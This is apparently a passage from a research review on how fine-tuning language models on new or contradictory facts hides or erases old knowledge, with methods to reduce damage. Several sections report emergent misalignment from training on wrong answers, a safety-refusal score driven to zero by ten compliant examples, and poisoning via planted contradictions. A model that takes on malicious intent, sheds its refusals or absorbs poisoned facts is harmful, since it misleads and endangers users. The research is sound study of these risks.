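| Remove a change that affects all facts alike | Little recovery | Recovery | Perhaps some recovery |
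| Offer the right answer among wrong ones | No better than a model that never learned the fact | Better than that model | Depends on whether the habit extends to this format |

One update can affect different facts in all of these ways. A successful recovery is more informative than a failed one, because a fact may survive in a form that the test doesn't detect.

### Traces in the log-probabilities

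O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of the invented facts they had written into Qwen3-4B. For each fact, they chose one standard statement and tracked its log-probability $\ell$, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole sentence. They then calculated how much of the original gain was left after all twenty updates:

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{written}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

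After training on repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases, counting each fact once per training run across three runs. The median share kept in these cases was 69%. Training on varied examples produced only three such cases.

A model can keep a large share of the log-probability it gained on a fact, yet the fact can still be useless in practice. Suppose a statement has a log-probability of −60 before the model learns it, −5 just afterwards and −22 at the end. The model has kept 69% of the gain, and the statement is still far more probable than it was at first. But its probability has fallen from about 1 in 150 to about 1 in 3.6 billion, so the model will almost never produce it.

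Some of the gain may also be unrelated to the fact. A model that has learned to spell "Zorvathine" will give the sentence about it a higher probability even if it has forgotten when the metal melts. Later updates may also have made sentences in this style more probable in general. A stricter test would compare the probabilities of "cooled" and "heated" after the same opening words. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one statement per fact and didn't show that the forgotten facts were recoverable.

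They also put each of the twenty facts back in the prompt after the updates. The models then answered 77% of the questions that required using the fact, so they could still reason with facts they had trouble recalling. But these models were trained on varied examples and had forgotten much less, so this result doesn't show whether the models in the 54 failed cases could have done the same.

The answers that an update replaces can survive too. O'Neill and colleagues describe work by Holmov and colleagues in which masking less than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of unseen ROME and MEMIT edits. This suggests that the edits mostly overrode the old answers without erasing them. But this is evidence only about the contradicted facts, not about unrelated facts such as those about tungsten.

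### Recovery by retraining or rewording

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether lost knowledge could be recovered. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, and was about 20% by the end of this training.

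To test whether the knowledge was still there, the researchers took copies of the model from different points in training, retrained each for one epoch on half of the questions about the original people, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the final copy scored 96%. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept the information throughout the collapse.

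Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that performance depends on knowledge and on "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task, and that the first steps of new training undo the alignment. In those steps, the weights moved within nearly the same space as when the model learned to answer questions about the original people. But the new questions were the same general kind as the old ones, so a change of question format can't be the whole explanation.

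In another of their experiments, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that made it fully obedient cut its safety score on harmful requests from 100% to zero. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals brought the score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model might learn a single general behavior like refusing afresh from ten examples, but it could not relearn thousands of people's birthplaces from so few.

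According to O'Neill and colleagues, Kotha and colleagues proposed in 2024 that forgetting happens because fine-tuning makes a model too likely to treat a prompt as an instance of the tasks it was fine-tuned on. Old behavior returned when the prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data. *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that performance on old tasks returned after supplying correct reasoning or adding irrelevant text before or after the question. The result with irrelevant text is more convincing, since correct reasoning can give away the answer.

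Task inference could have contributed to the losses in GPT-2-small, because the old facts and the contradictions were short statements of the same form. But the new facts also had that form, and training on them did little damage. Task inference could explain this difference only if contradictory statements taught the model a different or stronger response to prompts of that form.

### A shift shared by all the old facts

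Palit and colleagues offer a more precise account of how facts become hidden. They began with a small memory network in which the key for fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. The network turns a key into a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and reads an answer from it. When the network trains on new facts, the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact changes at a rate of approximately

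$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the new facts' hidden states. The equation has nothing specific to the old fact on its right-hand side, so all the old hidden states move together.

This shift is large if the new facts push in the same direction. Palit and colleagues created this condition by drawing all the new answers from one half of the vocabulary. Training then favored that half for every question, so its answers outranked old answers from the other half, though most of these old answers still ranked first within their own half.

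The rescaling step explains why the old facts can return. It keeps the hidden state at a fixed length, so a larger shared part shrinks the part that identifies each fact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift interferes with them too, and training removes it. Meanwhile, changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and slowly reduce recall permanently.

The researchers tested this account in OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They tracked 422 facts from CounterFact that the model had learned in its original training, and fine-tuned it on new facts about either invented people or little-known products. Recall of the old facts fell sharply with the invented people, partly recovered and then gradually declined, but with the products it never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name gives a clue to the kind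 of company that makes it, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it.

To check whether the old facts were still present, they subtracted the largest component of the total change in each weight matrix of the transformer's blocks. This component is the single pattern that accounts for the most change. Subtracting it restored most of the old facts in both cases, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect. It also lowered recall of the new facts, but once the model had partly learned them, the edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited one with the same accuracy on the new facts.

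The restored facts came from the model's original training, and subtracting part of an update can't teach a model facts it has lost. Recovering facts this way is therefore better evidence that they were only hidden than recovering them by retraining, though the result comes from one fairly small model.

The linear memory can explain the losses in GPT-2-small only if there is a common direction, which the shared shift could supply. But Palit and colleagues produced that shift with novel facts whose answers differed from the old ones. CounterFact's false answers overlap heavily with its true ones, so contradictions should push the model less towards a new set of answers, though they could still share a push away from memorized ones. Subtracting the largest component of the update in GPT-2-small would be an easy way to find out.

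### Distorted representations

Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, studied damage that looks harder to reverse. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in three circular orders. Each fact gives the entity that is one to four places clockwise or counterclockwise from another in one of the orders. The model learned 94% to 99% of these facts, and the entities formed a ring in a two-dimensional map of its internal representations.

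The researchers then used ROME to change one fact at a time and measured how far the entities moved relative to each other:

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert D_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

$D$ is the matrix of distances between every pair of entities' representations, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A false answer could be one to four places from the true one in the circular order. The table gives average results for facts in an order that ROME was supposed to leave unchanged.

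| Places between the old and new answers | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Distortion $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 67 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 75 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 75 | 27.3 |

A single contradictory edit could therefore ruin most of the model's knowledge or do almost no harm, depending on the new answer. This is similar to Osgood's finding that people forget less when the new answer resembles the old one. Theories that treat all wrong answers as equally different from the right one do not account for this effect.

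Nishi and colleagues also made corrective edits, which replaced the model's wrong answers with right ones. These edits made the model's facts more consistent with each other but lowered its accuracy by about 22 points, far more than edits that substituted a false answer one place away. How far an edit moves the model's answer may matter more than whether the new answer conflicts with other facts. Both kinds of edit replace an existing answer, so the experiment doesn't compare contradictory updates with novel ones.

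The size of the distortion raises a doubt about the measure. If the values are plain ratios, as the formula implies, a score of 27 means that the distances between entities became more than 20 times larger overall. An edit that inflates the representations that much may simply have broken this tiny model, and the loss of the ring may be one symptom. Accuracy fell as distortion rose ($r^2 = 0.905$), but the correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

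Nishi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the order of the months, such as changing the month eight months after January from September to August, July or June. The model's representations of the months normally form a ring. The further the false month was from the true one, the more distorted this ring became and the lower the model scored on a general reasoning test. Because the number of edits stayed the same, this is fairly good evidence that the choice of false answer affects unrelated abilities.

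A distorted ring doesn't prove that the facts are gone. Nishi and colleagues didn't test whether retraining the edited models or removing part of the edit would restore recall. Recovery seems less likely here than after the shift that Palit and colleagues found, because that shift mostly preserved the arrangement of the old facts and these edits destroyed it. Clemente and colleagues didn't measure the arrangement of facts in GPT-2-small, so it may have been preserved or destroyed.

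### Learning to answer falsely

Training on 1,000 contradictions could lower the loss partly by making false answers more likely in general. Training on new true facts wouldn't have this effect, so under this hypothesis contradictory updates should do more damage than consistent ones.

The best-known evidence for such generalization comes from research on emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended this finding to models trained on incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and science. The researchers wrote 6,000 questions for each area and trained separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, subtly incorrect and obviously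 incorrect answers.

In every area, training on incorrect answers caused misalignment, meaning that the model expressed malicious intent or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Training on correct answers to the same questions didn't, so the questions, their format and the amount of training can't explain the effect. When correct and incorrect answers were mixed, misalignment appeared with a quarter of the health answers incorrect, but only with three quarters of the code incorrect.

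Wang and colleagues traced the change with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features. Training on incorrect data strengthened features associated with toxic or sarcastic characters. Artificially strengthening a feature linked to sarcasm and satire made the model give factually wrong answers more often. That test involved no fine-tuning, so a change in how a model answers can lower its factual accuracy without erasing any knowledge.

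Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of correct code removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code, and that a similar number of correct health answers worked almost as well. This quick reversal is consistent with a change in the model's habits rather than a loss of knowledge. But they mainly measured misalignment, which is a different outcome from factual error.

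Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, came closer to testing for a habit of false answers. They used LoRA to train Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules, ranging from nearly right to absurd. They again trained control models on correct answers. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst.

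When the researchers asked questions that weren't in the training data, the model gave answers about as wrong as those it was trained on. But when they offered it the true answer alongside five wrong ones, it still favored the true one. So the model had learned to state falsehoods in reply to new questions while keeping information about the truth. However, truthfulness probes like those of Slocum and colleagues became worse at separating the kind of wrong answer used in training from the right one, which suggests that training had also changed how the model represented those answers.

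The models mostly kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A habit that affects open answers more than multiple-choice ones could leave those scores intact but lower scores on tests where the model completes a statement, and the drop would be mistaken for lost facts. Results from studies of forgetting could therefore appear to conflict even when the models have changed in the same way.

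Training on a single false fact had a smaller effect on general scores. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught the model false versions of twelve events, such as Britain voting to stay in the European Union, and compared this with training on the true versions. For the two events they checked, MMLU scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. Instruction-following scores were five to eight points lower after training on the false versions than after training on the true ones.

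The way the training data was written also mattered. Some of it came from a model instructed to answer falsely, and some from a model given a coherent description of a world where the false fact was true. The coherent version caused less misalignment for eleven of the twelve facts, so false content alone doesn't determine how strongly the habit spreads. CounterFact supplies false statements without describing a world where they are true.

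Other results suggest limits to the hypothesis. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a model trained on documents about one false fact showed almost no internal sign of treating that fact as false (a score of 0.006). It scored 0.324 on other false facts, so learning one falsehood didn't make it accept falsehoods in general. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written texts about villains didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, while instruction-and-response pairs based on the same content did. Results from chat models may therefore overstate the effect in GPT-2-small, which was trained on plain statements and had never learned to act as an assistant.

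Failures that seem to result from false content can have a simpler cause. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) compared models trained on true statements about capitals with models trained on false ones, both mixed with a small amount of repeated background text. The Llama model trained on true statements got all twelve main factual questions right, but when asked to choose between two options, it repeated the same passage in reply to all 768 prompts. The one trained on false statements gave 648 invalid replies. The cause was probably overfitting to the background text, but without the model trained on true statements for comparison, a reader could have blamed the false content.

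### A test for GPT-2-small

A recovery experiment could show how much of the knowledge GPT-2-small lost was erased rather than hidden. After training the model on the 1,000 contradictions, researchers would briefly retrain it on 200 of the 2,000 old facts and test it on the other 1,800. They would do the same retraining and testing with a copy that had never learned the old facts, to see how many it got right by guessing common answers. If the damaged model did no better than this copy, the old facts would probably be gone. If the damaged model's accuracy returned to around 93%, the contradictory training would have mostly hidden them.

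Retraining on true statements would also weaken a tendency to answer falsely, so researchers would need to test for that tendency first. They could do this easily with CounterFact, which pairs each true answer with a false alternative. For Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, they could compare the probability of French with that of the alternative language. If a model had lost the facts it was tested on, it should give the true answer the higher probability about as often as the copy that never learned them. If it did so much less often, it would still have information about the truth, since it couldn't otherwise avoid the right answers so consistently.

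The same comparison on the 600 CounterFact statements that GPT-2-small knew from its original training would show how broadly the model avoids true answers. If it avoids them there too, it has learned to answer falsely in general. If it avoids only the facts from the experiment, it has more likely learned to suppress recently memorized answers, and the 18% retention would be weak evidence about the danger to older knowledge.

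## Ways to update a model with less damage

Rehearsing old facts during a contradictory update reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. In one test, training on 100 false statements made Qwen3.5-9B lose 90% of the unrelated facts it had known, or 72% with the best form of rehearsal. Storing a new fact outside the weights avoids this damage, but models often fail to use the stored fact when a question depends on it only indirectly.

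A good method has to teach the model the correction and preserve its other knowledge. Most of the experiments below measured only one of the two, and a method can look safe simply because the model has learned nothing.

### Detecting contradictions before training

A developer who knew which statements contradict what a model has learned could handle them separately. Clemente and colleagues tried to sort statements into familiar, novel and contradictory ones before training on them. They ran each statement through GPT-2-small, recorded the activations, and computed the gradients that training on the statement would produce, without updating the weights. They then summarized each layer's activations and gradients by their mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles.

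They gave these summaries to two standard classifiers. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, and a support vector machine finds the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin. The support vector machine did slightly better. A second version used only the model's probabilities for possible tokens, which are easier to obtain than gradients. The table shows accuracy in percent. Guessing would score roughly 33%.

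| Information given to the classifier | Original GPT-2-small | GPT-2-small fine-tuned on the familiar facts |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| Gradients only | 91.5 | 89.7 |
| Activations only | 90.0 | 78.1 |
| Probabilities of the last three tokens and the whole statement | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| These plus the 100 likeliest tokens and the spread of all probabilities | 98.3 | 97.8 |

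The results for the original model are more relevant to real updates. The fine-tuned model had just memorized the familiar facts, so their gradients were probably close to zero and easy to recognize.

Even the 98.3% may overstate how well the classifier detects contradiction. Clemente and colleagues produced the novel facts by asking a language model for statements about imaginary names that were as far as possible from the originals. The results included "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan" and "Lorien Ilithar was born amidst the Elvish". A classifier could pick out such statements by their strange wording alone, without detecting whether they conflict with what the model has learned.

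The separation between familiar and contradictory statements is more convincing, because both use ordinary names. But a low probability for the last words might be enough to tell them apart. It is harder to distinguish a contradictory fact from a novel one when both are equally improbable, as in the two sentences ending in "Lyon". A fairer test would use true statements about real but obscure people and places for which the model has no settled answer.

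Contradictions are also probably much rarer in real training data than in this test. Suppose that 1% of a million statements contradict the model, and that the classifier is right about 95% of the contradictions and 95% of the other statements. It would correctly flag 9,500 contradictions and wrongly flag 49,500 other statements.

Asking the model directly is simpler when there are only a few updates. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, wrote pairs of old and new facts and asked their models whether each fact was true. They kept a pair only if the models accepted the old fact and rejected the new one, which removed about 30% of the pairs. This check doesn't distinguish a firm answer from a weak guess, but sampling many answers to the same question would help.

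Neither method shows whether the new claim or the model's existing answer is correct. A false claim that Lyon is the capital of France and a true report that Messi has changed clubs both conflict with an answer the model gives confidently, so someone still has to check the source.

### Rehearsing old facts

Zhang and colleagues found that facts with much-referenced answers were the most likely to flip, so they tested whether rehearsing such facts would protect the rest. Their method, PopAnchor, minimizes

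$$L = L_{\text{update}} + 0.1 \sum_{x \in A} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{before}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{after}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the new statements. The second penalizes any change the update makes to the model's predictions on a set of prompts $A$, called anchors. PopAnchor uses anchors that have the same answer as many other facts. The researchers compared it with choosing anchors at random, from facts with rarely referenced answers, or by similarity to the wording of the updates.

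The table gives flip rates in percent after batches of 100 false facts. Each run that used anchors had 100 of them. The tested facts shared no entities with the updates or the anchors.

| False facts and model | No anchors | Random | Rare | Similar | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 79.6 | 72.1 |
| CounterFact, Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 77.7 | 55.7 |
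| MQuAKE-CF, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Gemma-4-31B | 9.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Popular anchors did best every time, and they protected facts that the model hadn't rehearsed. But random anchors gave Qwen most of the same benefit. On MQuAKE-CF, random anchors cut its flip rate by 41 points, and popular anchors cut it by only 7 points more.

Similar anchors did worse than popular ones, although Kaplan and colleagues found that similar subjects interfere most. A separate language model chose the similar anchors by comparing the wording of questions, and similarly worded questions may not have similar representations inside the model being fine-tuned.

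PopAnchor had a smaller effect on single-fact updates, whose training data already included 500 other questions. It reduced Qwen3.5-9B's average flip rate on connected facts from 80% to 68%, compared with 75% for random anchors and 72% for rare ones. As few as five popular anchors helped.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether updates succeeded but report no success rates, so we don't know how many of the false facts the model learned with each kind of anchor. A penalty on changing old answers could lower the flip rate partly by limiting how much the model learns from the update. A fair comparison would stop each run once the model had learned the same share of the false facts.

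Some evidence suggests that rehearsal doesn't have to slow learning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained language models with 150 million parameters on ordinary web text and then on a small amount of mathematics, code or instruction-following data. Mixing web text into the second stage made the models better at predicting new examples of the target data. Without the web text, a model would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss, depending on the type of data. In Llama 3.1 8B, mixing in general instruction data raised accuracy on a web-navigation task by up to 4.5 points, from a baseline of 32.9%.

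Kotha and Liang suggest that a model may overfit a small training set less when it is also trained on other text. The same might apply to a correction of a few sentences. But they measured how well the models learned a new subject, not how many old facts the models kept, and they didn't test contradictions. Rehearsal data for a correction also needs to be checked for the outdated answer, since old text that states it could train the model to give it again.

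### Routine updates from web text

Updating a model with ordinary web pages can also retrain it on a lot of what it has already learned, even when no one planned this. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. Each model's average score on thirteen general tests stayed within one percentage point of its original score. Five of the six models also improved on questions about news from before the cutoff.

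Only 30–40% of the web addresses in the new data were new to the crawl. Öncel and colleagues think the rest, which the crawler had visited before, gave the models a review of older material. The new pages must have included some contradictions, such as changes of job or office, but the researchers didn't separate these from novel facts. Their results suggest that a model can absorb some contradictions without general damage when they make up a small share of the training text.

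The averages don't show how many correct answers each model lost. After the update, OLMo 2 7B corrected its answers to 26.0% of the older true-or-false questions, but gave wrong answers to another 9.3% that it had got right before. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 8.2% and lost 8.5%, so its accuracy hardly changed, although about one in six of its answers changed. Some of these gains and losses are probably lucky or unlucky guesses, which are common on questions with only two options.

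The models also varied in how much they learned. On true-or-false questions about news from after the cutoff, accuracy rose by 12.2 points in OLMo 2 7B but only 1.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. The best learning rates for absorbing news and for general abilities differed by about a factor of ten, so a developer can't optimize both at once.

### Writing a correction as a dated change

Clemente and colleagues suggest that a model should keep old and new information along with the context for each, as people do with Pluto. A correction might read, "Until 2006, astronomers classified Pluto as a planet. Since then, they have classified it as a dwarf planet." If the model can link each answer to its period, training doesn't have to remove the old one. Clemente and colleagues didn't test this idea.

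*History Matters* (2023), a paper on model editing, adds a start and end date to each fact. The old fact that Pluto is a planet becomes (Pluto, classification, planet, 1930, 2006), and the new fact about its classification starts in 2006. An edited model should answer questions about both periods. According to *PRISM Edit* (2026), most editing methods still overwrite the old fact.

Adding dates to the training text may not be enough to preserve old answers. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small language models from scratch on yearly records of invented people from 2000 to 2024. Birthdays stayed the same, while employers changed fairly often. A model trained on dated records in random order learned to answer questions about any year, but one trained on them in chronological order did well on the period it had just seen and quickly forgot earlier ones.

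Zhao and Zhu explain this by how much the date helps the model make predictions during a short stretch of training:

$$R = L_{\text{without year}} - L_{\text{with year}} = I(V; Y \mid F)$$

The two losses are the lowest any predictor could reach, first without the year and then with it. $V$ is the value to predict, such as the employer's name, $Y$ is the year, and $F$ identifies the person and the attribute. The right-hand side is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the year reduces uncertainty about the value when the person and attribute are already known. In chronological order, $R$ is close to zero because people rarely change employers within such a short stretch. In random order, two employers of the same person can appear close together, and only the year distinguishes them.

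This suggests putting dated statements of the old and new facts in the same training batches. Applying the result to fine-tuning is only an inference, since these models had at most 682 million parameters and were trained from scratch. The comparison was also between different years of the same facts, so it doesn't show whether dates would protect unrelated facts.

Training in random order kept the history but made later updates slower. Models trained in chronological order needed 27% to 58% fewer steps to learn a new fact. Zhao and Zhu compared overwriting a known person's latest value with adding a fact about a new person. In the smallest models, trained without dates, overwriting took 51 steps and adding took 37 after chronological training, compared with 88 and 59 after random training. Contradictory updates needed 1.4 to 1.5 times as many steps as novel ones, close to the factor of 1.4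 from the simple theory. Training stopped once the new answer became more probable than its strongest rival, so these figures measure how quickly the models learned, not how much damage the updates did.

Describing how a fact changed doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the change. Li and Goyal invented 1,000 realistic updates, such as a carmaker switching to its own software. For each, they generated five news articles about the events that led from the old fact to the new one. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for one pass over these articles, mixed with real news and a little older text. When a multiple-choice question offered both answers, Llama chose the new one 6% of the time and the old one 84%. Li and Goyal didn't test unrelated facts, so we can't tell whether this light training preserved them.

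One method did improve learning. Each training text was preceded by a passage about the subject that the model had written before the update, and this passage was excluded from the loss. The model thus learned the new fact in a context that resembled its old knowledge. It also wrote out its knowledge of the subject before answering each test question. Llama then chose the new answer 45% of the time, but it chose the old one just as often.

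### Keeping changeable facts outside the weights

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and puts them in the model's prompt. A developer can correct a fact by replacing a document, which leaves the weights unchanged and so can't damage other knowledge stored in them. However, the model may not use the correction.

Li and Goyal compared retrieval with training on the same updates. The table shows the percentage of times each method led the model to choose the new answer when the old one was also available. Without retrieval, the models wrote out their reasoning or memories before answering.

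| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Training on the articles | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| Training on the articles and rewritten versions | 19.7 | 40.4 |
| Training with the model's own earlier passages | 45.1 | 34.5 |
| Retrieval | 82.2 | 74.5 |

Retrieval did far better than any form of training, but Li and Goyal note that the test suits it unusually well. The questions named the subject and included wording from the documents, which made the right passages easy to find.

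They also wrote 60 questions that depended on an update without naming its subject. For example, a model might learn that the clothing chain H&M has left Russia but still recommend H&M to someone shopping in Moscow. The trained models' answers reflected the new fact at most 3% of the time. With retrieval, the figure was 17%. It rose to 70% when the researchers supplied the right passages, so finding those passages was the main obstacle. Even then, about a quarter of the answers reflected the old fact.

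*Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes a system that stores dated facts in a graph outside the language model. The model breaks a question into steps, which might help the search, and the system looks up the fact needed for each step. The system can therefore use a corrected fact in the middle of a chain of reasoning. Earlier facts stay in the graph with their dates.

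Comparisons between external memory and training aren't always fair. In *Engram Injection* (2026), for example, the external-memory systems receive dated records and the date each question is asked, while the models that store facts in their weights receive no dates. If external memory did better than training, the dates could be the reason.

### Reversing a medical guideline

Suppose a guideline recommended drug A as the first treatment for a heart condition until March 2026, when it switched to drug B because a large trial had found that A did more harm than good in these patients. A hospital's language model still recommends A.

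The developer should first confirm the change in the guideline itself, then ask the model about the treatment in many different wordings. If nearly every sampled answer is A, the correction contradicts a firm answer. If the answers vary, the update is closer to adding a novel fact. The developer should also record the model's answers to all the test questions before changing anything.

Retrieval is the safer first choice here because doctors need the current text and its date, and the guideline may change again. The main reason to also train the model is that the search may miss the guideline when someone asks for a treatment plan without mentioning it.

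The training examples should include what changed, when and why. Some should have questions about 2024 and others about the present, so that the answer depends on the date. Others should include a patient description and a request for a plan, or mention conditions for which A is still the right drug. Varied wording should help protect facts learned in earlier updates, as O'Neill and colleagues found, and leading up to the surprising answer may reduce priming. Entropy weighting would be a poor choice because it suppresses learning from the tokens that contain the correction.

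The developer should mix in other facts about A and B, a broad set of medical and general facts with widely cited answers, and some ordinary text. The developer can use the model's earlier answers for part of this material, after removing any that recommend A for the condition. A low learning rate is a sensible start, and training should stop soon after the model gives the new answer to questions it hasn't trained on.

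| Test | Example | Desired result |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | What is the recommended first treatment now? | Drug B |
| History | What did the guideline recommend in 2024? | Drug A |
| Indirect use | Write a treatment plan for this patient. | The plan uses drug B |
| Connected facts that should change | What monitoring will a newly treated patient need? | The monitoring for drug B |
| Connected facts that should stay the same | How does drug A work? | Same answer as before |
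| Unrelated facts | What is the chemical symbol for tungsten? | Same answer as before |
| General abilities | Mathematics, following instructions, using a document in the prompt | No clear drop in scores |

The test of unrelated facts needs to be large. If the model still knows all $n$ facts in a random sample of those it knew before, the developer can be about 95% confident that it has lost no more than $3/n$ of such facts. That limit is 6% for 50 facts and 0.3% for 1,000.

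To help find the cause of any damage, the developer can also train a second copy in the same way on a novel fact, such as the treatment for an invented disease. If both copies lose a similar amount of unrelated knowledge, the training method is probably the cause, and the developer can try fewer steps or a lower learning rate. If only the copy with the guideline change loses a lot, the contradiction is the more likely cause. The experiments support each of these steps separately, but none tests the whole procedure. If the updated model fails, the developer can go back to the old weights and rely on retrieval.

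### Planted contradictions and changes to values

Clemente and colleagues warn that an attacker might damage a model by exposing it to contradictions, for example through a coordinated misinformation campaign. They didn't test such an attack. The batches of 100 false facts show that heavy damage is possible, but false statements made up most or all of that training data, while someone who posts false pages on the web controls a tiny share of what a model learns from.

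Results from more mixed data are less alarming. In Li and Goyal's experiment, articles about 1,000 contradictions made up about 6% of the training text, and the models mostly kept their old answers. The web pages that Öncel and colleagues used presumably also contained many errors, yet general scores barely changed. But neither experiment was designed as an attack, and Li and Goyal didn't look for collateral damage, so a deliberate attack could still do harm.

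The risk is probably greater when outsiders supply much of a small training set, as they might if a company regularly fine-tunes its model on users' corrections. The company could limit how much any one source contributes and test the model on unrelated facts before releasing each update. Automatically rejecting every contradiction would block these attacks, but it would also block true corrections.

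Clemente and colleagues also ask whether trying to change a model's trained values would do the same kind of damage as changing its facts, but they offer no evidence either way. Results on facts may be a poor guide to values, because a value such as honesty affects how a model responds to many different requests, so there is no single answer for training to replace.

Wang and colleagues showed that training a model on incorrect answers in one narrow area can make it express malicious intent in others, and that a small amount of good data can largely undo this. However, they didn't compare reversing a value with adding one. To do so, researchers could train one copy of a model to reverse a preference it already has and another to adopt a preference on a matter where it has none, then check how much each copy's other preferences had changed.
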